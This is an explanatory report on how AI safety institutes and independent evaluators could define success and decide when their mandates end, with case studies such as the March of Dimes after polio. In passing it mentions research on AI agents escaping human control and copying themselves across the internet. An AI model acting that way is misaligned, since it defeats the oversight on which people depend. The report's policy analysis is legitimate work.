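# How AI safety institutions can define success and decide when their mandate ends

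## Safety institutions and the ways a mandate can end

AI safety institutions test advanced AI systems, study how those systems could cause serious harm, and tell governments, companies or the public what they find. Most of their work concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each institution has a *mandate*, the tasks and powers that a law, a minister or a company's management has given it. Most also have a mission, but few have a written condition for when that mission is complete.

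The lack of written criteria for judging a safety institution causes little trouble while everyone agrees that the danger is growing. It matters when someone proposes to close the institution or double its budget. Supporters can point to dangers that remain, critics can point to catastrophes that have not happened, and they have no agreed way to settle the question.

### Who creates them, who pays, who can close them

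An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, whatever its current name. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now on its third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the US government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

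Politicians create these bodies with public funding. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, set up a task force in 2023 and made it an official institute later that year, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The institute now reports funding of £66 million per financial year. Who can close such a body depends on how it was created. A legislature normally has to pass a new statute to close a body it created by statute, while ministers who created one by announcement can close or remake it the same way. In June 2025, for instance, NIST (2025) reported the US Commerce Secretary's plans to "reform" the American institute under a new name.

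*Independent evaluators* do similar work from outside both government and the AI companies. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether AI developers are on course to lose control of their most advanced agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. It began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later split off. Most of its funding comes from donations, and a little comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it a great deal of free access to their models. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of its donors, so METR is not fully independent of government. A nonprofit's board can close it, and its donors can close it more gradually by moving their money elsewhere.

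Apollo Research, another evaluator, took a different route and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors now pay for its product work, while philanthropists still support its governance and some of its research. Directors and shareholders can close a company of this kind. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

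A safety team inside an AI company has the simplest arrangement. Management creates it, the company pays the salaries, and management can dissolve it without anyone else's approval, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team in 2024. TIME noted that before governments had their own institutes, only the companies could do this sort of safety testing, and they had a market incentive to proceed whatever the tests found.

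These companies also have some power over institutions they do not own, because an evaluator can do very little without a model to test. In 2023, British officials asked for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request because, according to TIME, they thought it more important to keep the companies friendly. Britain still lacks statutory powers for model access, a gap identified in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A company could therefore end much of an institute's useful work by refusing access, even if the institute kept its staff, budget and name.

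### Four endings

A mandate can end by completion, when the institution has achieved its purpose and closes. For example, a parents' committee formed to raise money for a playground can disband once the playground opens. The Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, larger associations that opposed British rule in the American colonies, also dissolved once the Revolution had achieved their purpose. But clear-cut success is fairly rare, as the sociologist David Sills observed in the encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations*.

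An arrangement expires when a date or event arrives and nobody renews it, as with a one-year parking permit. In British tax law, every Finance Act contains some provisions that apply to a single tax year and then lapse, according to a written answer in Hansard (2004).

Someone with the authority to abolish an institution can do so whether or not its work is done, just as a council can cut a night bus that people still ride.

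Absorption means that another body takes over an institution's tasks, its staff or sometimes just its name. When a small school merges with a larger one, for example, parents find out over the following year whether the merged school has kept the music lessons.

Of these endings, only completion involves a claim about the danger. Expiry shows only that time has passed. Abolition shows that somebody had the power to close the institute and a reason to do it, which may have been to save money. Absorption is the hardest to interpret, because the work may continue unchanged or may dwindle inside a department with other priorities. A minister who wants to save money can also announce that the institute has completed its task, and without a written condition for completion, nobody can show that the announcement is false.

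### The vocabulary of finishing

A *finite task* has an end state that people can reach and recognise, such as publishing a first standard method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. A *standing function* recurs as long as the thing it deals with exists. For example, testing each new model before release will remain a standing function as long as companies keep releasing models.

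A *completion criterion* is a written condition that, once shown to hold, means a task is finished. For a town that wants to get rid of its lead water pipes, one such criterion is "No tap in the town gives a lead reading above the legal limit in two consecutive annual surveys." This criterion is *falsifiable*, meaning that a possible observation would show it to be false. "The town's water is safe" is not a completion criterion, because it does not specify which reading at which tap would count against it.

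A *sunset clause* ends a law or a body on a set date or event unless someone renews it. According to the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause*, legislators use one when they think Parliament should get the chance to decide again on the merits after a fixed period. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament a brief history of sunset clauses* gives the example of counterterrorism powers that Britain passed after the attacks of September 2001. They would expire in 15 months, though a minister could extend them for 12 months at a time.

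A *review clause* requires a law to be assessed by a set date but does not itself end the law, even if the assessment is damning. For example, it might require a minister to report after five years on how well the law has worked. According to the explanatory notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, the reviewer may also have to consider whether the law's objectives remain appropriate and whether they could be achieved another way.

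The sunset clause may not be the stronger tool, because it could weaken an institution before its mandate expires. In the parliamentary debate in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 2* (2007), a speaker said that regulators might stop issuing penalties as the end date approached, and that local authorities would have less reason to follow guidance from a body with a limited life. An AI safety institute could have the same problem in its last year. For example, a company that didn't want to share its next model could negotiate slowly until the institute closed.

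Institutions that nobody ends can undergo what sociologists call *goal displacement*, in which an organisation's procedures or its own survival replace its purpose. Robert Michels was the first to notice it, in the German Social Democratic Party, according to the dictionary entry *goals-displacement*. *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957) illustrates it with the case of Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. US officials then refused him citizenship papers because the Antarctic expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence.

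Merton argued that an organisation needs reliable staff, so it trains them to care about the rules, and they come to care about the rules for their own sake. He thought self-interest only partly explained this, since officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes that others impose on it. Without any bad faith, a safety institute's staff might similarly keep running tests that no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, because they built those tests and run them well.

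*Goal succession* is the adoption of a new purpose after the old one is achieved or abandoned. When the world wars ended, the American National Red Cross was too large for disaster relief alone, and it added public health work and a blood donor programme. Few people would call that a failure. The sociologist Peter Blau, whom Sills quotes, thought that organisations are constantly under pressure to find new objectives as they achieve the old ones, both to motivate their members and to justify their existence. When an organisation uses public money, the worry is that it can adopt a new purpose without anyone outside it having agreed.

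*Problem perpetuation* is conduct by which an institution keeps alive, or keeps finding, the problem that justifies it. For example, a pest-control firm on an annual contract has little reason to block the hole where rats get in. In the writer Clay Shirky's words, "Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution." Kevin Kelly, who named the principle in The Technium's *The Shirky Principle*, added that they often do so inadvertently. The "keeps finding" part of the definition is hard to apply to AI. An institute that announces a new category of risk every year may be reporting honestly on a fast-moving technology, or it may need next year's grant, and it can be a long time before outsiders can tell which.

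### Continuing too long and stopping too early

An AI safety institution can stay open too long, after the need for it has passed, which wastes public money and the time of scarce researchers and eventually makes its warnings less credible. It can also close too early, while the danger remains. The public then loses the institution's protection, along with a team, methods and working agreements with companies that took years to build.

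The usual safeguards against closing an institute too late or too early each make the other error more likely. An automatic end date makes an institute less likely to outlive its purpose, but more likely to close during a dangerous period because a legislature was too busy to renew it. A rule that the institute stays open until someone proves AI safe has the opposite effect, and probably means that it never closes. Only better evidence about whether the danger has passed reduces both errors, and such evidence is unusually hard to get for AI.

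One reason is the speed of AI progress. In September 2026, the UK's AI minister, citing tests by the AI Security Institute, told Parliament that frontier models could be relied on to finish longer and longer cyber tasks, with the length doubling every five months from late 2024 onwards, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, task length would increase eightfold (three doublings) in fifteen months, the first term of those British counterterrorism powers. It would increase roughly four-thousandfold (twelve doublings) over a five-year mandate, though it isn't safe to assume the trend would last that long.

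At that pace a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about its successor, so an institution can easily stop too early. It can just as easily continue work that is no longer needed. METR used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things that AI systems would probably be able to do at some point, but has since removed it because they can do it now. A programme set up to give early warning of that ability would have no purpose left, though a programme to defend against it would be urgent.

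The worst harms are rare or have not happened yet, so years without a catastrophe could mean that the safeguards work, that the danger was never real, or that it is real but has not yet led to a catastrophe. Direct tests can also be inconclusive. The British institute tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release and found no significant risks that were not already known, according to TIME's sources. A sceptic could conclude that the testing is unnecessary, while a supporter could conclude that it should continue until it finds something. An institute cannot safely wait for the danger to become obvious either, since METR warns that events could by then move too fast for people to respond.

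In October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the AI Security Institute and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). These are the right people to ask, but they all have a stake in the answer. The former employees gave up jobs over their view of the danger, the companies have products to sell, and the institute has a budget to defend.

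Independent evaluators also have conflicting incentives. Apollo Research expects demand for its work to keep growing as AI capabilities and risks grow, which is a reasonable forecast but also the basis of its business. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, conceded that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The examples included the free access that AI companies provide and donations from those companies' employees, though METR has since stopped accepting the donations. Having a stake in the outcome does not make an institution wrong, but it is a good reason to write down the condition for success before anyone knows which answer it will favour.

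### The order of decisions

Anyone who writes such a condition has five decisions to make, and the order matters because each one depends on those before it.

The drafters first separate the finite tasks in the mandate from the standing functions, which are never complete and so can't have a useful completion criterion. For each finite task, they then set a falsifiable criterion for completion and decide what evidence would count for and against it. Only then can they sensibly choose an end date, because it has to leave time to collect the evidence. If they choose the date first, the mandate ends on that date whether or not the evidence shows that the tasks are done.

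The drafters choose the judge next, because they need to know what the evidence will look like before they can say who is competent to assess it. They also need someone who gains as little as possible from either decision.

Last, the drafters settle what happens after closure. Some duties outlast the main task, such as keeping confidential test results secure. Each of these *residual functions* needs a named new owner before the old one closes. The drafters also need a *reopening trigger*, an observable event, fixed in advance, that restarts a closed programme. If an institute stopped testing for some ability because no model came close to having it, the trigger might be the first model to pass a named test of that ability. The drafters would also name the official who would then have to act.

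## What current AI safety charters say about success and ending

Governments have mostly not decided how to define success for an AI safety institute or when its mandate should end. Their founding documents describe at length what an institute should work on but include very little about when it could stop.

Three texts show the pattern. The main British one is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that ministers presented to Parliament. The American one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill text dated 16 June 2026 that would write the American centre into law. The third is the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, whose review clause, Article 112, covers both the Act and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

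The table shows whether each text specifies an end state, a way to measure progress, an end date, who judges success and who takes over the work.

| | UK: mission and functions in the founding paper | US: June 2026 bill | EU: Article 112 as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | None; the mission is to "minimise surprise" | None; the centre must ensure "continued leadership" | None |
| Measure | None | A yearly description of "any" goals and metrics | Whether the AI Office has enough powers |
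| End date | None | Five years after enactment | None, but a review of the office by 2 August 2028 |
| Judge | None named, so ministers decide by default | Congress, by renewing the law or letting it lapse | The Commission, which runs the office |
| Heir | None | None, but an optional study of moving the centre | None, but a report must consider a new EU agency |

### Britain's mission to minimise surprise

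In the founding paper, ministers gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise for Britain and the rest of the world when AI advances quickly and unexpectedly. It would start with three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and helping governments, companies and researchers share information. It would not be a regulator or be responsible for decisions to release a model.

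This mission is to "minimise" surprise, and since less surprise is always better, there is no level at which staff could say they had finished. They could still make the mission measurable, for instance by writing down before each major release what they expected the new model to be able to do, so that outsiders could later count the misses. Ministers did not include any such exercise in the three functions.

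A good score on that exercise would measure the institute's foresight, not the public's safety. An institute that correctly predicted a catastrophe but failed to prevent it would still get a perfect score. If AI progress stalled for a few years, surprise would fall to almost nothing even if the institute did nothing.

Ministers also decided that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe". According to the paper, tests may miss some of a model's abilities and may not show that its safeguards work. This is scientifically sensible, but it rules out the most obvious end state, because no number of good test results would establish that the institute's job was done.

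The closest thing to an exit rule applies to individual research projects. The institute would concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or did not do, which gives it a reason to drop a line of work once somebody else takes it up. Nobody extended that rule to the institute as a whole, though the paper's reasons for creating it could be used to do so. Ministers justified a government body partly by arguing that companies' safety research had no common standard and that outsiders could not verify companies' test results. Both conditions could change. Ministers also argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. That will probably stay true, so some testing would have to remain inside government even if the rest of the institute's work became unnecessary.

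The AI Security Institute has since described its purpose a little differently. *Our Research Agenda* says the government set it up to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. This has the same problem, because each new model creates something else to understand. The agenda gives some numbers, including more than 80 automated tests of cyber abilities and a set of 50 tasks for measuring whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. But these are counts of tests built, and the institute could double them in a year whether the danger rose or fell.

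### The British institute in late 2026

Britain's institute still has no statute, so ministers can move it or change its tasks by announcement. In July 2026, they moved responsibility for it from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). The science department lost its functions to other departments. At the end of November, the footer on the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still placed the institute in its former department.

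The move makes the Cabinet Office a poor candidate to judge the institute impartially, because the department is now responsible for testing AI's dangers and also leads on getting the civil service to use more AI. That doesn't show that anyone has interfered with the testing.

Parliament is not well placed to rule on whether the institute has completed its mandate either. The select committee that has taken the closest interest in the institute exists to examine the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which does not run the institute. The committee has also struggled to get a meeting. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), the same committee under its older name, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that almost two months had passed before anyone confirmed its July request for one.

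Meanwhile, the institute's list of tasks has grown. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it is testing the latest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), added a "significant role" in shaping international technical standards. Narayan also said the institute had over a hundred technical staff, and recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

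Narayan's point was that laws achieve little when the state lacks the expertise to enforce them. The comparison also suggests that the minister sees the institute's work as permanent, since factory inspection is a standing function. The comparison is awkward, though, because the institute, unlike the four inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

By October 2026, Taylor had asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and had described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. The answer depends heavily on which purpose is meant. The institute can succeed without legal powers if it exists to inform ministers, but not if its job is to stop companies from releasing dangerous models.

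In its report of 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee called for a separate regulator and listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

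Britain has no definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds. This gap, the first on the committee's list, matters most for deciding when a mandate ends, because without a threshold nobody can show that a risk has fallen to an acceptable level. The committee thought that the government should decide which risks society accepts, with researchers informing the decision and Parliament holding ministers to account. This division of labour is reasonable and would also suit a completion criterion, since scientists can measure how often a safeguard fails but their training doesn't equip them to decide how many failures the public should accept.

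A separate regulator could also take over duties such as testing new models if the institute ever closed. However, none of the ten gaps concerns how to tell whether the institute itself is succeeding. This omission is understandable because the committee thought the danger was growing, but ministers are also most willing to agree to a test of the institute's success while the danger is growing.

### The letter of 29 November

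Eleven days after the committee's report, the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) became public the next day, when Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) has the transcript.

In the passages Burnham read out, the directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They did not know how far it would go. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

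Nothing in the founding paper would settle whether this letter was a success for an institute whose mission was to minimise surprise. A supporter would say it was, because in-house experts gave the head of government a clear warning. A critic could reply that Burnham's remark that the prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months" sounds as if the government had just been surprised.

The letter also returns to a claim from the 2023 founding paper, in which ministers wrote that people's ability to develop powerful AI systems was outpacing their ability to make them safe. In its November report the committee used almost the same words, describing the most capable models as "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". The directors were more cautious and wrote only that AI development *could* outpace oversight and control. A government could define the end of the institute's emergency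 work as the point when control catches up. But after three years nobody has published a way to measure the gap, so nobody can tell whether it has widened or narrowed since the institute opened.

Burnham responded with four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risks, and an effort to get the most benefit from AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the core of this approach is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Because of the word "always", no amount of evidence could show that this condition had been met for good, though a single clear case of lost control would show that it had failed. It describes a standing function, so it would be a mistake to wait for it to be completed.

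### An American end date with no test attached

The Commerce Department set up the American institute inside NIST in 2023, also without a statute of its own. The June 2026 bill, which still had blanks for its number and sponsor, would give it one. It would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST and authorise $20 million a year for it, less than a third of what the British institute reports.

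The bill sets deadlines for getting started. The department would have to establish the centre within 60 days and appoint a director within three months, and the centre would have to define a "covered frontier system" within 180 days. Each of these tasks is finite, with an observable result and a date. The centre's main activities, however, are open-ended. It would measure risks from AI systems, support the exchange of information about them, and ensure that the United States keeps its lead in AI research, development and evaluation. Keeping that lead depends on what other countries do next, so the task can never be finished.

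The director would also have a lot of control over how much work the centre has. The director would define the "covered frontier systems" that the centre tests, and could update the definition whenever that seemed appropriate. This flexibility is useful because a definition fixed in statute would soon be out of date. But a director could also widen the definition to make the centre look busy, or narrow it to please the companies.

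Two provisions concern success and ending. One requires the Commerce Secretary to send Congress an annual report that includes "any goals, priorities, and metrics" for guiding and evaluating the centre's activities. The other terminates the whole section of law five years after enactment.

Nothing connects them. The Secretary has to describe the metrics but does not have to report how the centre scored on them, and because of the word "any", a Secretary with no metrics could apparently comply by reporting that there were none. When the five years are up, the law lapses whether the centre has met all its goals or none of them. Congress would have to decide on renewal with perhaps five annual reports in hand, and none of them would need to contain the one thing it most wanted to know. (Whether sunset clauses make legislatures look harder at such things is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

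The funding period doesn't quite match the end date either. The bill authorises funding for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, and fiscal year 2032 begins in October 2031. If the bill became law in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, with about ten months of funding still authorised. This looks like a drafting mistake, but it suggests that nobody had planned the centre's final year in much detail.

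The sunset clause might not close the centre. It ends a section of law, and the Commerce Department has run the institute since 2023 without that section, so it could presumably carry on afterwards. The legal arrangements around the work would certainly lapse. These include a special power to hire up to 15 technical experts, an exemption from freedom of information requests for what companies share, and a ban on governments using that information to regulate them. Other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, might still cover some of the records. But a company sharing test data in the fourth year could not be sure who could read it in the seventh, and the bill has no provision for what happens to the files.

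Another American bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026, sets end dates for testbeds (shared facilities for trying out AI systems) and prize challenges, where an expiry is more natural. A prize challenge ends when someone wins or the deadline passes with no winner, and either outcome is informative. Ending such programmes can do little harm to the regular testing of new models, as long as someone else is doing that testing.

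### Reviews that only look upwards

The EU AI Act sets firm review dates but no expiry date. Under Article 112 as adopted, the Commission must evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028, including whether the office has enough powers and competences for its tasks and whether to upgrade it and increase its resources. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on the Act as a whole, including the possible need for a separate EU agency to fix problems with enforcement.

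These questions are useful, but they all concern expanding the office. The Commission need not consider whether the office could shrink or hand back a task that no longer matters. The office is also part of the Commission, so the Commission would be assessing its own staff and deciding whether to recommend more money for them.

The American bill also favours expansion. It allows but doesn't require the Commerce Secretary to study whether the centre should move within the department or become an agency of its own, and to recommend "any additional authority" and a level of funding. The listed topics don't include closing the centre or transferring any of its work. When a review can only recommend expansion, its recommendation is weak evidence that expansion is needed. Perhaps the drafters on both sides of the Atlantic thought that the danger would obviously grow, and they may well be right.

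### Evaluators and the people who pay them

METR and Apollo Research, the independent evaluators, work outside these laws. In practice, their funding rules serve partly as a charter, because they determine who can end the work.

METR's dependence on donors subjects it to a kind of continuous review by people with no product to sell. But donors can misjudge the danger or leave for unrelated reasons. METR's central question, about loss of control, also needs a new answer for each generation of models, so a reassuring answer this year would give donors no good reason to stop funding the work next year.

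Apollo's product business depends on customers as well as investors, and customers pay for tools that solve their own problems. A company might still need help monitoring unreliable AI agents long after the worst risks had gone, so Apollo could thrive after fulfilling its original purpose. It could also lose its customers to a cheaper competitor while those risks remained. Apollo's mission director would be responsible for distinguishing commercial success from progress on the mission, but the rest of the board could outvote the director.

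### What the new names changed

In February 2025, ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and some evidence supports each interpretation of the change.

The institute's change of name from "safety" to "security" suggests a narrower scope. According to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), the government had taken AI safety to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, whereas security usually implies an attacker. In 2023, ministers planned evaluations of biased outputs and systemic discrimination, but neither appears in the descriptions of the six risk areas in the later research agenda. When the government announced the new name, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

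On the other hand, much of the institute's work looks like safety work under another name. The founding paper already put both safety and security in its scope. The later research agenda still covers autonomous systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight, as well as manipulation and risks to society. Peter Kyle, technology secretary at the time of the change, wrote in a 2025 letter about the institute that risks might come from the models themselves and not only from malicious people using them. The directors' warning to Burnham in November 2026 was about losing control of AI, a risk well beyond a narrow idea of security.

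Goal succession is the least convincing reading of the British renaming, because the old purpose was neither achieved nor abandoned. The research agenda gives criminal misuse its own area and opens with AI's contribution to economic growth, but both concerns were present in 2023, when cybercrime was already on the list and ministers hoped that safer AI would lead to wider adoption. The renaming mostly changed the label, though it did cut one peripheral part of the remit.

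Though small, that cut matters because work on bias dropped off the list of priorities without anyone having to show that the problem was solved or that another body had taken it on. If the mandate had included a written criterion for finishing that work, ministers could still have ended it early, but they would have had to admit that it was unfinished.

The United States went further in 2025, when its institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Commerce Department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The June 2026 bill continues in that direction. It does not use the word "safety", and it would require the annual report to Congress to compare American AI capabilities with those of foreign adversaries. The bill mentions misuse, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not the loss of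 human control.

Making national competitiveness a new purpose looks like a partial case of goal succession. It is partial because the centre would still test frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, much as the original institute did. A bill also shows only what its drafters want, and the centre's staff may go on doing broader work than the text describes. In the best-known example of goal succession, the March of Dimes took up a new cause after a vaccine had largely beaten polio, whereas the US government demoted the goal of AI safety without achieving it or claiming to.

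The later American names are weaker evidence. The bill calls the body the Center for AI *Security* and Innovation in the main text and the Center for AI *Standards* and Innovation in the entry for the table of contents, and both shorten to CAISI. The centre's present name, CAISSI, reflects wording chosen far above the centre and probably changed nothing about its work.

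## How often institutions outlive their purpose

Organisations sometimes outlive their purpose, but nobody knows how often. Political scientists have counted how many US government agencies closed and when, but not how many closed because their work was done. Individual cases, above all the March of Dimes, show more clearly what happens after an organisation succeeds.

### The March of Dimes after polio

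President Franklin Roosevelt created the March of Dimes in January 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Its mission was "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio, and Roosevelt chose a former law partner, Basil O'Connor, to run it. Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, describe how it used tens of millions of small donations to fund research, train health workers and help patients with their bills. The March of Dimes was originally the name of a fundraising campaign.

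O'Connor recognized early that the foundation would outlive its purpose. In 1951 Jonas Salk, whose research the foundation funded, began developing a vaccine. O'Connor told Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the Red Cross, that leading the foundation was like running General Motors and knowing that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". Glasser joined the foundation in 1953 to plan its future.

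Glasser compiled national statistics on disease and disability, found 16 areas that needed urgent attention, and wrote 28 criteria for judging them. *Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025) lists some of the options from the foundation's archives, including dental health, the common cold, muscular dystrophy and juvenile delinquency.

On 12 April 1955, Salk's vaccine was declared safe and effective. When reporters asked what the foundation would do next, O'Connor said it was considering mental health, the greatest single problem facing Americans. The health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled this with regret in an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006). She never learned why O'Connor chose something else.

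The foundation's deliberations suggest some reasons. In November 1956 O'Connor, Glasser and two colleagues met in the Bahamas to choose from a shortlist of old age, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. They worried that the stigma of mental illness would put donors off and that volunteers would have little to do. O'Connor thought the public saw help for the old as welfare. Arthritis and birth defects suited the foundation better, because both affected children and required similar rehabilitation to polio. A virus might also cause arthritis, in which case the foundation could use its expertise in virus research.

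These are mostly reasons why a cause would suit the foundation, not reasons why the cause needed a new charity. One of Glasser's essential criteria was that the problem should threaten people of every region and class, because the foundation relied on small gifts from a great many people. Glasser also wrote to O'Connor in 1954 that donations often rested on "fantasy hope", and that even a slight promise of a cure someday would sustain that hope. A charity can't help anyone if nobody will fund its cause, so this reasoning is less cynical than it sounds. But once an organisation starts looking for a new purpose, its own survival becomes one of the criteria for choosing it.

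In July 1958, O'Connor announced a new programme covering arthritis, birth defects, viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system, as well as polio. He called the foundation a "flexible force", and one of the questions he prepared to answer was whether the programme was "a blank check to do whatever you choose".

The foundation initially estimated that there were more than 600 birth defects, from webbed toes to conditions that no baby survives, while a federal programme for disabled children tracked only six. Experiments have found that people can widen a category without noticing, but the foundation did it on purpose. Dron argues that birth defects were even harder to eliminate than germs, which "ensured long-term program viability". The foundation had replaced a goal it could reach with one it would probably never reach.

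### Had the foundation finished its work?

The foundation may not even have achieved its original goal when it adopted the new ones. According to the Lasker Foundation's *O'Connor, Basil*, polio cases in the United States averaged 38,700 a year in 1950–1954, and there were still 5,500 in 1957. In April 1959, O'Connor complained that 98 million Americans had not had a single dose of the vaccine, according to the Washburn Review's *People fail to take Salk vaccine shots* (1959).

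Roosevelt's mission statement, to lead a fight, didn't define an end state. The foundation had succeeded by 1955 if success meant a working vaccine, but not if it meant a vaccinated population or the end of the disease. Chief Justice Earl Warren suggested both answers at a conference for O'Connor's 65th birthday, when he said that the foundation had "effectively conquered polio" and was within arm's length of its goal, the extinction of the disease, according to Time's *After Polio, What?*.

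Contributions peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and then fell for ten years. By 1959 the foundation's chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for that care but stopped in 1960. That year he also told chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a new research fund, and committed the foundation to supporting the construction and operation of the Salk Institute, a biology research centre in California.

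O'Connor eventually paid the hospitals what they were owed by moving money from richer chapters to poorer ones. But polio patients, whom Roosevelt had founded the charity to help, lost their financial support while the charity was investing in its next purpose. A vaccine could not help someone who was already paralysed. Their care was a residual function, and nobody had arranged for someone else to take it over.

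The foundation recovered after it narrowed its aims. In 1964 it gave up its arthritis work to a reorganised charity, the Arthritis Foundation, and concentrated on birth defects. Donations rose in 1965 for the first time in a decade. The charity later campaigned for regional networks of intensive care units for newborns, and according to March of Dimes' *Our mission* it now works on maternal and infant health. This work is useful, so the case is a poor argument for closing every organisation that achieves its goal. It better supports deciding in advance who will look after the people who still depend on an organisation's original work.

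### Why a new goal was easier than closure

Before choosing a new cause, the foundation asked outside researchers about its strengths. In 1954 the Gallup organisation surveyed 2,000 members of the public and the foundation's local leaders and volunteers. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and another 1,000 members of the public. The sociologist David Sills drew on the Columbia research for his 1957 book, *The Volunteers*. According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the book raised the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job.

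The foundation's structure made adopting a new goal much easier than the other options. It had 3,100 local chapters, which volunteers ran almost entirely by themselves, according to the March of Dimes. These volunteers knew how to knock on doors, organise an annual march and collect small sums from their neighbours, skills that were not specific to polio. Headquarters could adopt a new goal by persuading them to carry on with familiar work, whereas closing would have meant disbanding thousands of groups of friends and neighbours and losing a fundraising network that had taken almost twenty years to build.

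The researchers concluded that the foundation could probably expand into other health programmes if it kept its local chapters and its core of middle-class volunteers. O'Connor went further and said closing such an organisation would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

There is reason to be careful with this research, because the foundation commissioned it and the surveys mainly tested whether the foundation *could* take on another cause, not whether the country needed it to. The researchers' optimism also proved premature. Although the volunteer structure made it easy to decide to continue, the change itself was difficult. Many chapters still thought of themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation", and more volunteers than expected left when headquarters merged chapters to save money.

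The staff of an AI safety institute have similarly general skills. People who can build a test for one dangerous ability can usually build one for another, so adopting a new goal will nearly always look easier than closing. The big difference is that taxpayers can't stop funding a government institute when they think its work is done, whereas millions of donors stopped giving their dimes when they thought polio was over, well before O'Connor was ready.

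An organisation can also survive without succeeding. The Townsend movement campaigned for old-age pensions during the Depression and then faded. Sheldon Messinger, who studied its decline in 1955, started from the observation that the organised part of a social movement may stay intact long after the movement has lost momentum. Anyone who checked only whether the Townsend organisation and O'Connor's foundation still had offices and officers would have put them in the same category, even though the foundation had lost its cause by winning and the Townsend organisation because public enthusiasm declined.

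### How many agencies close

Many people think that government agencies almost never close, and a 1976 study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman seemed to confirm this. Of the US federal organisations that existed in 1923, only 27, or about 15%, had disappeared by 1973.

Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they are. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) points out that he compared lists of agencies from 1923 and 1973, so he missed every agency that opened and closed between those years. He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones.

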